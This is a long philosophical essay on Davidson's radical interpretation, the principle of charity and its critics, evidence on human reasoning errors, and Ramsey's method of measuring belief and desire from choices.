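In the 1930s the logician Alfred Tarski showed how to construct theories of this kind for artificial languages. He required the words on the right of each T-sentence to translate the sentence on the left. Tarski could take translation for granted because he wanted to explain truth. Davidson wanted to explain meaning, so assuming translation would have made his account circular. He instead took truth for granted and required only that the T-sentences be true. Most of the criticism he faced arose from this reversal.

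### Holding a sentence true

In Davidson's version, the interpreter's evidence is which sentences the speaker holds true and in what circumstances. These circumstances involve things that the speaker and interpreter can both observe, such as rabbits and showers, whereas Quine had used patterns of light. As Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas explain in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, an interpreter may know that someone holds a sentence to be true without knowing which truth he takes it to express. For example, a visitor to a church service in an unfamiliar language can often tell that the congregation accepts what it is reciting.

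Whether a speaker holds a sentence true depends on both what the sentence means and what the speaker believes. A man called Kurt accepts "Es regnet" because the words mean that it is raining *and* he believes that it is. An interpreter could infer his belief if she knew what the words meant, or make a fair guess at the meaning if she knew his belief, but she knows neither. Davidson called holding true the "vector of two forces" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*). The difficulty resembles that of separating the belief and the desire behind the act of the woman with the umbrella.

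The interpreter starts by holding belief constant, which means assuming that people are mostly right about what is plainly going on around them. Suppose that on Saturday at noon Kurt holds "Es regnet" true and it is raining near him. After many such observations, of Kurt and of others, she concludes that German speakers hold "Es regnet" true when and only when it is raining near them. This is an ordinary generalisation about behaviour. If she also assumes that speakers are usually right about rain, it supports the T-sentence, which states when "Es regnet" *is* true. The support is never conclusive, since anybody can be wrong about the weather, so she keeps whichever theory fits best overall. Her assumption that speakers are mostly right is a principle of charity, and Davidson needed a separate argument that she is entitled to it.

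He also proposed an order for the interpreter's work. She first identifies the logical words, such as "not" and "and", by seeing which sentences a speaker always accepts or always rejects, and how accepting one sentence relates to accepting or rejecting others. She then turns to sentences that a speaker accepts or rejects as the scene changes. She leaves until last the sentences on which speakers disagree, or whose acceptance does not follow visible changes.

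### A language of six sentences

In an invented example, an interpreter spends some evenings with a woman whose language she does not know, and asks her about six sentences on five occasions. In the table, "yes" means that the woman accepts the sentence and "no" means that she rejects it.

| Scene | Tolu | Mepa | Ne tolu | Tolu ka mepa | Tolu ka ne tolu | Oru tolu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Rain, no wind, frogs silent | yes | no | no | no | no | no |
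| 2. Rain, wind, frogs calling | yes | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| 3. Dry, wind, frogs silent | no | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| 4. Dry, no wind, frogs calling | no | no | yes | no | no | yes |
| 5. Dry, no wind, frogs silent; she is indoors while a boy throws water on the roof | yes | no | no | no | no | no |

The woman accepts "Ne tolu" exactly when she rejects "Tolu", so "ne" behaves like "not". She accepts "Tolu ka mepa" only when she accepts both "Tolu" and "Mepa", so "ka" behaves like "and". She never accepts "Tolu ka ne tolu", as one would expect of a contradiction. The interpreter can work this out without knowing what "Tolu" means or what the weather was, because she is comparing the woman's verdicts with one another. But she has to assume that the woman does not contradict herself, and she must have identified yes and no correctly. If she has swapped them, "ka" will behave like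 "or", "Tolu" will seem to mean that it is dry, and the table will still make sense. She could discover the mistake only from something outside the table, such as the woman calling out "Tolu!" as a shower begins.

With the logical words settled, the interpreter turns to the sentences about weather. The woman accepts "Mepa" in both windy scenes and in no others, so it probably means that it is windy. "Tolu" could mean that it is raining, in which case the woman was wrong in scene 5, or that water is falling on something nearby, in which case she was right every time. An interpreter who wanted only to make her right as often as possible would choose the second reading. But anybody sitting indoors might have made the mistake about rain, so it should not count for much against the first. To check, the interpreter takes the woman outside, where the boy is still throwing water. The woman looks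 at him and now rejects "Tolu". If it had been about falling water, she would have had no reason to change her mind. So "Tolu" means that it is raining, and the interpreter has also learned that in scene 5 the woman believed it was raining when it was not.

The woman accepts "Oru tolu" whenever the frogs are calling, whatever the present weather. The sentence might mean that the frogs are calling, in which case she is always right. Or it might mean that it will rain tomorrow, and she might take the frogs as a sign. Suppose it rains the day after only half of these evenings. On the second reading she is then wrong half the time, but "tolu" keeps the meaning it has elsewhere. The interpreter therefore tries a new sentence, "Oru mepa", and finds that the woman accepts it on evenings when the sky is red, whether or not the frogs are calling. On the first reading, the interpreter would have to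 learn a separate meaning for each sentence beginning with "oru". If "oru" means "tomorrow", one rule covers them all. "Soon" would fit equally well so far, but the woman says no when the interpreter asks "Oru tolu?" with a storm about to break.

The interpreter's theory now has five axioms:

1. "Tolu" is true at a time if and only if it is raining near the speaker then.
2. "Mepa" is true at a time if and only if it is windy near the speaker then.
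3. "Ne" followed by a sentence is true at a time if and only if that sentence is not true then.
4. Two sentences joined by "ka" are true at a time if and only if both are true then.
5. "Oru" followed by a sentence is true at a time if and only if that sentence is true the next day.

The interpreter can use these axioms to interpret sentences she has never heard. By the fifth axiom, "Oru ne mepa" is true today if and only if "Ne mepa" is true tomorrow. By the third, that holds if and only if "Mepa" is not true tomorrow, and by the second, that holds if and only if it is not windy near the speaker tomorrow. She also attributes a few beliefs to the woman: that frogs announce rain, that a red sky announces wind, and, for a few minutes in scene 5, that it was raining. She observed neither these beliefs nor the meanings, but accepted them together because they fitted the woman's answers better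 than any other combination she considered.

### Foster's objection

The word "means" does not appear in those axioms, and in 1976 the philosopher John Foster argued that a theory of truth could be correct and still fail to give meanings. For example, because snow is white and grass is green, it is true that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if grass is green. This T-sentence meets Davidson's only requirement, that it be true, but someone who relied on it would not understand the German.

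Davidson replied that a T-sentence is always part of a larger theory. A theory that entails "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if grass is green" would need axioms to produce it, for instance that "Schnee" refers to grass and that "ist weiss" applies to green things. By the same axioms, German speakers who point at snow and say "Das ist Schnee" would be saying something false. He added that T-sentences have to hold as laws and not just by coincidence. If grass were brown, "Schnee ist weiss" would still be true as long as snow was white, so the T-sentence about grass fails this test even though it happens to be true.

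These replies deal with grass, but not with every deviant theory. Suppose the interpreter changes her first axiom so that "Tolu" is true if and only if it is raining near the speaker *and* two plus two is four. The new axiom fits every line of the table, carries over smoothly into longer sentences and, since arithmetic could not have been otherwise, holds in every possible circumstance. But it is still wrong about what "Tolu" means. The best reason to reject it is that small children who cannot count accept "Tolu" when it rains, and the interpreter would have to credit them with an opinion about arithmetic that explains nothing else they do. This is a good reason, but it depends on how well the whole interpretation makes sense of the speakers, and the truth theory itself does not provide it.

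Foster also worried that an interpreter could know the right theory without knowing what the speaker's sentences mean. She may know that "Tolu" is true if and only if it is raining, yet not know that "it is raining" gives its meaning, because many other sentences would also be correct there. Davidson answered that she must also know something about the theory. Robert Williams sets out the options Davidson left open, the most demanding of which is that she knows the theory and knows that it passes the tests of radical interpretation. Ludwig holds that she must know what the axioms state, and that each one uses a term from her own language that translates the speaker's term. She can then move from "is true if and only if" to "means that".

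Many critics thought this undermined Davidson's project, since he had removed translation from the theory and now seemed to need the interpreter to rely on it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he replied that the theory itself must not rely on notions such as meaning, but what an interpreter knows about the theory may. This reply is consistent, and Davidson had never thought that a T-sentence states what a sentence means. But Foster was right that a truth theory is not enough. Davidson's proposal therefore depends on whether the tests of radical interpretation can replace Tarski's appeal to translation, so that any theory that passes them gives the meanings of sentences. Khatchirian (2018), in *Truth, Meaning, and Interpretation*, reports a consensus that the proposal is still hard to justify, though she thinks there is a promising way to do it.

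### Does anyone start from nothing?

Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore, in *Holism: A Shopper's Guide* (1992), attacked the scenario itself. Real linguists, they argued, rely on knowledge of other languages and on assumptions about human psychology and how human languages work. Children learning a first language have no such experience, but on the view Fodor shared with Noam Chomsky, they are born with strong biases about what a language can be like. So the success of linguists and children does not show that anyone could succeed on Davidson's evidence alone, and perhaps nobody could.

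Quine's description of his linguist makes their point plausible. He admitted that in practice she would hear "Gavagai" once near a rabbit, try a couple of scenes to rule out "White" and "Animal", and settle on "Rabbit", because she expects any people in rabbit country to have a short word for rabbits. The interpreter of the six sentences relied on expectations too. She assumed that a short sentence was more likely to be about rain than about either rain or thrown water, and she considered that frogs might be a sign of the weather because people she knew had thought so.

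One reply is that Davidson was asking about justification. *Davidson's philosophy of language of the field linguist* calls radical interpretation "reconstructive epistemology", meaning that it sets out how someone could ultimately justify an interpretation, however they reached it. A linguist may assume that a new language resembles known ones, but if challenged, she will have to point out that people interpreted those languages correctly. That claim must in turn rest on evidence that does not presuppose any meanings. The reply works less well for a child, whose assumptions may not come from earlier interpretation. If a child is born expecting words to pick out whole animals, nobody inferred that expectation from evidence, yet it may be what makes the child's conclusions correct, and the evidence alone might still be too thin to justify them.

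Davidson could also say that radical interpretation is closer to ordinary life than it looks. He wrote that interpretation is "domestic as well as foreign". When a friend says that he has put the milk in the oven, a listener has to decide whether he did something odd or used the wrong word, so she has to work out both what he believes and what he means. But she does this while assuming that he uses thousands of other words as she does. Fodor and Lepore can therefore accept that belief and meaning trade off in ordinary conversation without accepting that anyone could work out both from scratch.

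### What radical interpretation was meant to explain

Davidson used an idealised interpreter, with unlimited patience and no preconceptions about the language, to answer the question "What is it for words to mean what they do?" Verheggen (2018), in *Davidson's Semantic Externalism*, points to his introduction to *Inquiries into Truth and Interpretation*, where he poses this question. He did not offer the method as a description of how linguists or children proceed, and it would be a poor one.

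If the procedure could succeed, it would show that someone could learn what people's sentences mean from facts about which sentences they accept, and when, alone. That would be a substantial result, but it would not show that meaning *consists* in whatever such an interpreter would find. Davidson drew this further conclusion because he held that meaning is essentially public, so that nothing about what a speaker means could be hidden from an interpreter who had all the relevant evidence. He thought people learn language by watching what others say about things in plain view, and he saw no room in that process for a meaning that made no difference to observers.

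Davidson drew large conclusions from what a successful interpreter would have to assume about a speaker. According to *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, they include the claim that only creatures in communication with others can think. A philosopher who believes that people are born with much of what they need for language, or that meaning depends partly on events in the brain, can learn a good deal from Davidson about how belief and meaning depend on each other in what people say. But she has no reason to accept that whatever an interpreter must assume about speakers is true of every creature that thinks.

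## Why assume that the person interpreted is mostly right and rational?

The interpreter of the six sentences relied on the principle of charity when she assumed that the woman was usually right about the weather and did not contradict herself. Davidson admitted that the name was misleading, since he was not asking anyone to be kind. He thought that nobody could understand a speaker without some assumption like this. But psychologists have collected much evidence that people reason badly, which seems to make the assumption false.

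### From a name to a whole mind

Neil Wilson named the principle of charity in 1959 and used it to decide whom a name refers to. He imagined a man called Charles who says just five things about "Caesar": that he conquered Gaul, crossed the Rubicon, was murdered on the Ides of March, was addicted to the ablative absolute (a construction in Latin grammar), and was married to Boadicea. The first four statements are true of Julius Caesar, while only the last is true of Prasutagus, the British king who married Boadicea. Wilson's rule is to choose the person who makes the most statements true, so Charles means Julius Caesar and is wrong about the marriage.

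Counting stops working once the rule covers beliefs as well as statements. In *Charity, Self Interpretation, and Belief*, Jackman (2003) points out that someone who thinks John has exactly three dogs is also committed to his having more than one, more than two, fewer than four, and so on endlessly. Jackman therefore weighs commitments by how firmly the speaker holds them. The weightier of two commitments is the one the speaker would keep on learning that one of them was false. If Charles would abandon everything else he says about Caesar before he gave up the claim about the marriage, he may mean Prasutagus after all.

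Saul Kripke's examples seem to count against any rule of this kind. Many people know of Kurt Gödel only as the man who proved a certain theorem. If somebody else had proved it, Wilson's rule would make their word "Gödel" refer to that other person, but most philosophers think these speakers would still be talking about Gödel and would be wrong about him. Jackman answers that the rule applies to a speaker's whole language at once and gives more weight to firmer commitments. A speaker who learned the truth would probably drop the claim about the proof and keep using the name for the man others call Gödel, which suggests that the commitment to using the name as others do was firmer.

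Wilson wanted the principle to explain what makes a word refer to a thing. In 1960, Quine turned it into advice for translators, saying that beyond a certain point, a speaker's silliness is less likely than a bad translation. Ten years later he made a stronger claim about sentences that nearly everyone in a community accepts without hesitation. A translator should turn these into sentences that are true and, if possible, just as obvious. For example, if people refuse to accept a sentence when it is raining, the sentence probably does not mean "It is raining." Jackman notes that this advice gives translators little help with words that appear only in less obvious beliefs.

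Davidson extended charity to everything a person thinks and says, and made two demands that are easy to confuse, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls coherence and correspondence. Coherence requires the interpreter to find attitudes that mostly fit together, so that the speaker reasons logically and does what makes sense given his beliefs and desires. Correspondence requires her to find that he is mostly right, as she sees it, about the world they share, especially about things in plain view. Someone can meet one demand and fail the other. A man who wrongly thinks his neighbours are spies may have a consistent explanation for everything they do, and a forgetful man may have mostly true beliefs without noticing that two of them conflict.

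Neither demand requires the interpreter to agree with everything. Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, gives the example of two people watching a ketch sail past. Ketches and yawls both have a small second mast behind the main one, but differ in where it stands. When one person says "Look at that handsome yawl", he may have mistaken the boat, or he may use "yawl" for what others call a ketch. If he has good eyesight and a clear view, the second explanation is more plausible. If the interpreter knows that he is short-sighted, she should conclude that he made a mistake. Davidson's policy is to interpret speakers as being right as far as possible, subject to simplicity and to what we know about how people go wrong.

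### One guest at a party

Richard Grandy argued in 1973 that interpreters should aim at something other than truth. In his example, Paul has just arrived at a party and says, "The man with a martini is a philosopher." The man in front of him is drinking water from a martini glass and is not a philosopher. The only guest with a martini is a philosopher, but he is in the garden, where Paul can't see him.

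An interpreter who only maximised true beliefs would say that Paul has a belief about the man in the garden, because that belief would be true. Hardly anyone would interpret him that way. Grandy instead proposed a principle of humanity, on which the pattern of relations we ascribe among a person's beliefs, his desires and the world should be as similar to our own as possible. Anyone in Paul's position would take the water for a martini, so on this principle Paul has a false belief about the man in front of him.

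Davidson could accept this verdict, since the mistake is easy to explain. According to *Skeptical hypotheses and 'omniscient' interpreters* (Reynolds, 1993), Davidson apparently thought that we make people intelligible by interpreting them as right, so nobody has to choose between the two principles. His demand for coherence supports the same conclusion. Suppose Paul wants to meet a philosopher, walks up to the man with the water and asks him about Hume. This makes sense if Paul's belief is about that man, but not if it is about somebody in the garden.

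Lewis's version states exactly what the interpreter and the other person must have in common. Since the interpreter in Lewis (1974) has every physical fact about the imaginary Karl, she knows what evidence he has met with in his life. Let *M* be a method of learning, which takes a life history of evidence *E* and produces a set of beliefs *M(E)*. Lewis's charity requires that a single method account for both sets of beliefs:

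*M*(our evidence) ≈ our beliefs

*M*(Karl's evidence) ≈ the beliefs we ascribe to Karl

Paul has seen a martini glass but not the garden, so the method that taught us what people usually drink from such glasses would lead him to the false belief. If he had grown up somewhere people drank water from them, the same method would lead him to believe it was water. Lewis likewise requires people's desires to grow out of the same basic values in different circumstances. He therefore allows people to disagree about almost anything, provided that differences in their histories explain it.

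Timothy Williamson proposed that interpreters should maximise knowledge rather than true belief. Nothing connects Paul to the man in the garden, so a belief about that man would be true only by luck, and would not be knowledge. If we interpret Paul as thinking about the man in front of him, we can credit him with knowing that the man is there, that he is holding a glass, and what shape it is, even though Paul is wrong about the drink and the profession. Williamson therefore agrees with Grandy about Paul without asking what people like us would think. They could disagree about a guest who can smell alcohol across a room. Such a guest may well know that the glass contains water, although an ordinary person would believe it contained a martini. Grandy could reply that we should imagine having the guest's sense of smell, but the more adjustments like this we make, the less our resemblance to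 him explains.

### Could most of someone's beliefs be false?

Davidson thought that interpreters have no alternative to charity. An interpreter must match many of a speaker's sentences to conditions in the world before she has any interpretation at all, even a mistaken one. From this he drew the much larger conclusion that nobody's beliefs about the world could be mostly false.

Reynolds sets out two reasons for this assumption. The first is that an interpreter has to start from the causes of a speaker's beliefs. If a man accepts a sentence only when he is looking towards a running rabbit, she takes him to believe that a rabbit is running by, which requires her to believe it too. The second is that a belief needs related beliefs around it. Someone who knows no modern science may be quite wrong about what clouds and the sun are made of and still believe that a cloud is passing before the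 sun, because he knows that clouds bring rain and shade and that the sun gives light and heat. If he denied that clouds have irregular shapes or appear in the sky, we would have little reason to think that he had any beliefs about clouds.

At most, these considerations show that interpreters must agree with the people they interpret. They might agree and both be wrong. In 1977 Davidson tried to rule this out by imagining an omniscient interpreter:

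1. An omniscient interpreter could interpret any believer.
2. She would use the same method as everyone else, so she would agree with most of what the believer thinks.
3. Everything she believes is true.
4. So most of what the believer thinks is true.

Richard Foley and Richard Fumerton objected that Davidson shows only what would be true if an omniscient interpreter existed, and that a world with one might differ greatly from ours. Reynolds avoids this objection by choosing a world that resembles ours in every non-mental respect, except for whatever is needed for the interpreter to exist. If non-mental facts fix what people believe, people have the same beliefs in both worlds, and each belief is either true in both or false in both.

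Barry Stroud raised a harder objection. He accepted that interpreters must find agreement but denied that agreement guarantees truth. Thorpe (2017), in *Radical interpretation, scepticism, and the possibility of shared error*, illustrates this with two brains in vats, wired to the same hallucination. Each correctly interprets the other as believing that it is sunny and that they both have hands, and each agrees, but both are wrong. Imagining an omniscient interpreter does not help, because we could equally imagine one whose beliefs are all false. If she too could interpret anyone by finding agreement, everyone would be mostly wrong. To rule her out, Davidson would already need a reason to think that massive error is impossible. According to *On the Conceivability of an Omniscient Interpreter* (2009), which defends the omniscient interpreter argument, Davidson withdrew it twenty-two years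 after publishing it.

Thorpe thinks that Stroud misread Davidson. He takes Davidson to require interpreters to match sentences with the conditions that actually cause people to accept them, not just with what the interpreters believe those conditions to be. The brains in vats would then be misapplying the method. Presumably, some state of the computer that feeds a brain causes it to accept "It is sunny", so on a correct interpretation its beliefs might be about such states and mostly true. This repairs the step from agreement to truth, but the argument now depends heavily on the claim that typical causes fix what beliefs are about.

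McGinn (1986), in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, rejects that claim. He thinks an interpreter should attribute perceptual experiences first and beliefs afterwards. On this view, a brain whose experience is just like seeing a rabbit may believe there is a rabbit, whatever produces the experience. Reynolds answers with a story about aliens who raise human embryos in empty space. The aliens make light strike the humans' eyes and food appear in their mouths exactly as if they were on Earth. The people raised this way go through the motions of putting on make-up and driving cars, so at first sight they seem to be wrong about everything. Reynolds thinks they are not, because they have spent their lives adjusting to conditions that really feed or injure them.

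His case is convincing only for people who have always lived like this. If a surgeon put someone's brain in a vat last night, her word "rabbit" got its meaning from years of contact with rabbits, so she is wrong when she thinks she sees one today. Even people raised by the aliens could not discover their situation by reflecting on what they believe. So if Davidson's argument succeeds, it shows that someone who has always lived like this has mostly true beliefs, but she can't learn from it what those beliefs are about.

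### A language nobody could translate

Davidson used similar reasoning against conceptual relativism, the view that other people's concepts may be so different from ours that their thoughts have no counterparts in our own. Benjamin Lee Whorf had said something like this about speakers of Hopi, and Thomas Kuhn about scientists on either side of a scientific revolution. Davidson pointed out that Whorf explained in English what Hopi sentences meant, and that Kuhn described old theories very well in modern terms.

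Davidson treated a conceptual scheme as a language, or a set of languages that people can translate into one another. A completely alien scheme would then belong to a language that nobody could translate into ours, and he asked what would make it a language at all. The relativist might answer that it organises the world or experience. But organising a closet means arranging the things in it, and if the aliens' words sort the same things as ours, we can begin to translate them. The relativist might instead answer that the scheme fits experience. Davidson argued that fitting all possible evidence is no different from being true, so an alien scheme would have to be largely true but impossible to translate. He thought nobody could make sense of this, because we do not understand truth independently of translation. He cited Tarski's test for a theory of truth, which relies on translation.

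Davidson thought we can make sense of partial failures of translation, because successful translation elsewhere lets us say where the failures are. But if foreigners reject a sentence that translates one of our firmest convictions, we never have to conclude from the evidence that they have different concepts rather than different beliefs. He did not conclude that everyone shares one conceptual scheme, because he thought we can make sense of schemes being the same only if we can make sense of their being different.

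Many critics reject the step from Tarski's test to the claim that any language must be translatable into ours. We can use the test to check a theory of truth for a language we already understand, but this does not imply that other languages contain no truths. Thomas Nagel, in *The View from Nowhere* (1986), imagined people who never develop beyond a mental age of nine. They could not understand much of what other adults say about physics, and if one of them argued as Davidson does, that person would wrongly conclude that there was nothing more to understand. We might be in the same position relative to some other creature.

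Davidson considered a similar case, in which we can translate Saturnian and the Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but we cannot translate Plutonian. He replied that we would have to ask how we knew that the Saturnians were translating, and then whether we had understood them correctly. This shows that we might never be able to confirm that Plutonian is a language. It does not show that Plutonian isn't one, unless one already thinks that only what an interpreter could recognise counts as language. Kuhn himself replied that learning a language is different from translating it. An anthropologist might learn a people's language as their children do, yet find no English sentences for some of what they say.

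### Linda and the four cards

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known evidence that people's judgements can be incoherent in 1983. They described Linda, an outspoken woman of 31 who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination, and asked students which was more probable: that she is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Of 142 students, 85% chose the second. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second cannot be more probable than the first.

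Peter Wason's card task, from 1966, seems to show that people also have trouble reasoning with "if". Each of four cards has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides show A, K, 4 and 7. People are asked which cards they must turn over to find out whether this rule is true: if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. In early experiments with 128 students, 59 chose A and 4, 42 chose A alone, and only 5 gave the right answer.

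Before concluding that these people reason badly, an interpreter has to consider whether they used a word differently, as with the yawl. The students may have taken "probable" to mean that a story is coherent, or "bank teller" to mean "bank teller who is not a feminist". Tversky and Kahneman tested both possibilities. When they avoided the word "probable" and asked which statement students would bet on, 56% of 60 still chose the feminist bank teller. When they changed the other option to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57% of 75 still made the mistake. Different understandings of the words seem to explain part of the original result, though neither version removes both ambiguities.

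Later experiments made the error less common without eliminating it. In an experiment Klaus Fiedler published in 1988, the error rate fell from 91% to 22% when he asked how many of 100 people like Linda fit each description. Ralph Hertwig and Kahneman, who disagreed about how much this wording helps, ran joint experiments with Barbara Mellers and reported in 2001 that people still made the error with several versions of it. In 2010, Gary Charness, Edi Karni and Dan Levin found that 58% of people answering alone made the error, compared with 33% when they were paid for a right answer. Among groups of three who could earn money, the rate was about 10%.

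People also do far better on Wason's task when the rule is about what someone is allowed to do. In 1982, Richard Griggs and James Cox asked 40 students to check the rule that anyone drinking beer must be over 19. Twenty-nine chose correctly, though none solved the version with letters and numbers. A review of 228 experiments by Marco Ragni, Ilir Kola and Philip Johnson-Laird (2018) found the same advantage for rules about permission and duty. Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater suggested in 1994 that choosing A and 4 can be reasonable if people treat the rule as a hypothesis about many cards and look for the most informative evidence. That would make the students more rational, but only if they were answering a different question from the one Wason asked.

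### How much rationality does interpretation need?

These results rule out the idea that people are always coherent, and nobody could be. In *Minimal Rationality* (1986), Christopher Cherniak considered how long it would take to check 138 independent beliefs for consistency with a truth table, which lists every combination of true and false. The table would have 2¹³⁸ lines, or about 3.5 × 10⁴¹. A computer that checked each line in the time light takes to cross a proton would need longer than the universe has existed. Cherniak concluded that to have beliefs at all, a person must make some of the inferences that follow from them, but need not make all of them.

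Davidson could accept this and still reply that the experiments do not refute charity altogether, because an interpreter can identify one error only by assuming that the person gets a great deal else right. Tversky and Kahneman could identify a mistake about Linda only because they assumed that the students understood "and", remembered the description and were trying to answer the question. Had the students also said that Linda was a man and that bank tellers work in forests, the researchers would have suspected a problem with the language.

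But this reply does not show that the background has to be *rational*. Stephen Stich argued, in a 1985 paper and then in *The Fragmentation of Reason* (1990), that when we ascribe beliefs we compare people with ourselves, and we are not perfectly rational. We can easily understand the mistake about Linda because most of us feel tempted to make it. If somebody regularly inferred from "it is raining and windy" that it was not raining, we would doubt that he meant *and* by "and", though his mistake is just as simple to state. Interpreters are relying on resemblance, as we would expect from Grandy's principle. Stich added that creatures too unlike us to count as having beliefs might still have inner states that guide them well, and he did not see why it should matter if our word "belief" did not apply to them.

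### People and creatures unlike us

Humanity and Lewis's version of charity are therefore reliable only to the extent that the interpreter resembles whoever she is interpreting, as both principles assume. She has independent evidence that other people resemble her, since they have similar bodies and needs and have mostly learned from other humans. She may have much less evidence of a resemblance to a creature whose origins she doesn't know.

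Suppose a spring has made a stranger ill on five mornings, and on the sixth he drinks from it again. If he learns as we do, he expects to be ill, so he must want the illness or something that comes with it. If he dislikes illness as much as we do, he must learn differently, perhaps because he thinks a good drink is due after five bad ones. Under Lewis's rule, the interpreter should look for something in his past that would make his behaviour sensible, such as a teacher who told him the illness would cure a worse disease. If she finds nothing, she has to give up the assumption that he learns as we do or the assumption that he shares our values, and the rule doesn't specify which.

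The interpreter can still check whether an explanation of the stranger's behaviour fits the other things he does. If he thinks that bad luck runs out, he should also put his hand back into a fire that has burned him five times. If he wants to be ill, he should seek out other things that make him ill. This check assumes only that his attitudes form some stable pattern, which need not match hers. But she still needs some assumptions about how he learns, because if she allows every possible way of learning, she can always find one that gives him beliefs that make his behaviour sensible.

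It would be better to treat the stranger's likeness to us as a matter of probability. Suppose she runs some tests, and what she sees is ten times as probable if he learns in the odd way as if he learns as we do. If she started out 95% sure that he learned as we do, Bayes' rule leaves her about 66% sure. If she started at 50%, it leaves her at about 9%. Both conclusions are reasonable, so she needs to know how much reason she had to expect a resemblance before the tests.

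Assuming shared values is harder to justify than assuming shared beliefs about what is in plain view. Rain causes people to believe that it is raining, so an interpreter can start by attributing that belief to someone standing in it, but nothing in the scene is related to a desire in the same way. Williamson's rule does not require us to assume that others are like us, but it concerns what they know and gives little guidance about what they want. If a stranger avoids every danger to himself, an interpreter has good evidence that he wants to stay alive. To conclude that he also cares whether she lives, she needs further evidence from his behaviour or some reason to think that he is like her.

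## Can choices alone show what an agent believes and what it wants?

An interpreter who can't assume that a stranger shares her values might try to measure his beliefs and desires from his choices, without guessing at either first. The Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey worked out how to do this in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability". He assumed that people choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the person's credence that it will happen. This assumption rests on the theory that people do whatever they think most likely to get them what they want. Psychologists had given up that theory, but Ramsey thought it was close enough to the truth to be useful, as Newton's mechanics still is.

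### Ramsey's method

The traditional way to measure a person's belief is to offer a bet and find the lowest odds they will accept. But someone who refuses to bet on rain may just dread losing the money, so Ramsey needed an event whose probability he could establish before knowing how much the person valued the stakes.

Say that the interpreter can offer the man a concert ticket, a book, a coffee or nothing. She asks him to choose between two gambles on a coin. One gives him the ticket if the coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, and the other gives him nothing for heads and the ticket for tails. If he prefers the ticket to nothing but doesn't mind which gamble he has, his credence in heads must be 1/2. To see why, let *h* be that credence, and let *t* and *n* be the utilities of the ticket and of nothing. His indifference means that

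*ht* + (1 − *h*)*n* = *hn* + (1 − *h*)*t*

which rearranges to (2*h* − 1)(*t* − *n*) = 0. Since *t* and *n* differ, *h* is 1/2. The calculation requires that the man doesn't care how the coin lands, apart from what he wins. Ramsey called a proposition of this kind ethically neutral, though he meant nothing moral by it.

She can now use the coin to measure utility. A utility scale, like the Celsius scale, has an arbitrary zero and unit, so she assigns a utility of 0 to getting nothing and 1 to getting the ticket. If the man is indifferent between having the book for certain and tossing the coin for the ticket or nothing, the book has a utility of 0.5. If he is indifferent between having the coffee for certain and tossing the coin for the book or nothing, the coffee has a utility of 0.25.

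Finally, she asks about rain. Suppose he is indifferent between having the coffee for certain and a gamble that gives him the ticket if it rains and nothing if it does not. His credence in rain is the utility of the coffee, measured from the worse outcome of the gamble, divided by the gap between the two outcomes:

(0.25 − 0) / (1 − 0) = 0.25

Ramsey's method needed ethically neutral propositions, and philosophers have often questioned whether these exist. Elliott's *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality* offers a version of his system that does without them. Ramsey also built some of the laws of probability into his definitions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey*, he presupposed that a person's credences in a proposition and in its negation add up to 1. His method therefore cannot detect credences that break this rule.

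Ramsey wanted to measure belief as a basis for action, not by how confident people felt. Suppes (2006), in *Ramsey's Psychological Theory of Belief*, explains that Ramsey distrusted such feelings because people hold many of their firmest beliefs with hardly any feeling at all. Ramsey compared belief to electricity, which physicists had studied through its effects without knowing what it was. Suppes replies that the physicist James Clerk Maxwell was not satisfied with this, and thought a complete theory would have to describe the motions that produce the effects. Ramsey's method gives a number for someone's belief that it will rain, but does not explain what in them leads them to choose as they do.

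### Nineteen students and a die

Davidson tried out Ramsey's idea nearly twenty years before he published "Radical Interpretation". Davidson, Siegel and Suppes tested nineteen students, one at a time, with gambles for small sums of real money, and described the experiment in *Some Experiments and Related Theory on the Measurement of Utility* (1955). Their book about it, *Decision Making*, appeared in 1957.

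Coins were unsuitable because students in early trials often preferred to bet on heads. The researchers instead had a die made with one nonsense syllable on three faces and another on the other three, and all nineteen students treated the two syllables as equally likely. They assigned a utility of −1 to losing 4 cents and +1 to winning 6 cents. The researchers then varied the stakes to look for the sums that each student valued at −5, −3, 3 and 5. Because they did not offer fractions of a cent, they could only find upper and lower limits for each sum.

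These limits implied further choices that a student would make if he had such a utility scale. Fifteen students made all of them, leaving aside offers in which one option was a guaranteed sum. They were not simply maximising money. One student had to choose between a gamble that would win him 6 or 11 cents and one that would lose him 4 cents or win him a larger prize. Someone who cared only about the average payout would switch to the riskier gamble once the prize passed 21 cents, but this student switched between 14 and 18 cents. Of the other four students, two did not want to gamble with their pay, and two were very tense and seemed to know that they were choosing erratically.

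The researchers used a four-sided die to measure credence. They told seven of the fifteen students that the die was fair, and offered them bets on one of its sides with three different sets of stakes. For five students, the three measurements were consistent with a single credence. For four of those five, that credence was below the true probability of 0.25, so they seem to have underestimated the side's chance of coming up.

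This is a success for Ramsey, though a narrow one, because the researchers picked events that nobody could care about and stakes that mattered very little. Davidson and Suppes (1956), in *Experimental Measurement of Utility by Use of a Linear Programming Model*, also tried a prize other than money, records of classical music. Many of the students' preferences were circular. A student might prefer one record to another, that one to a third, and the third to the first. No scale of utilities fits choices like these. Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, started from a simpler difficulty, that people offered the same options twice do not always choose the same one.

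### When the weather changes the value of the prize

The statistician Leonard Savage developed Ramsey's idea into a full theorem in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He described an act by the outcome it would have in each possible state of the world. Taking an umbrella, for example, leaves a woman dry but burdened if it rains, and merely burdened if it doesn't. Savage proved that if her preferences among acts obey certain axioms, there is exactly one set of credences and one utility scale, apart from the choice of zero and unit, on which she always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. Mathematicians call this kind of result a representation theorem because it shows when numbers can represent someone's preferences.

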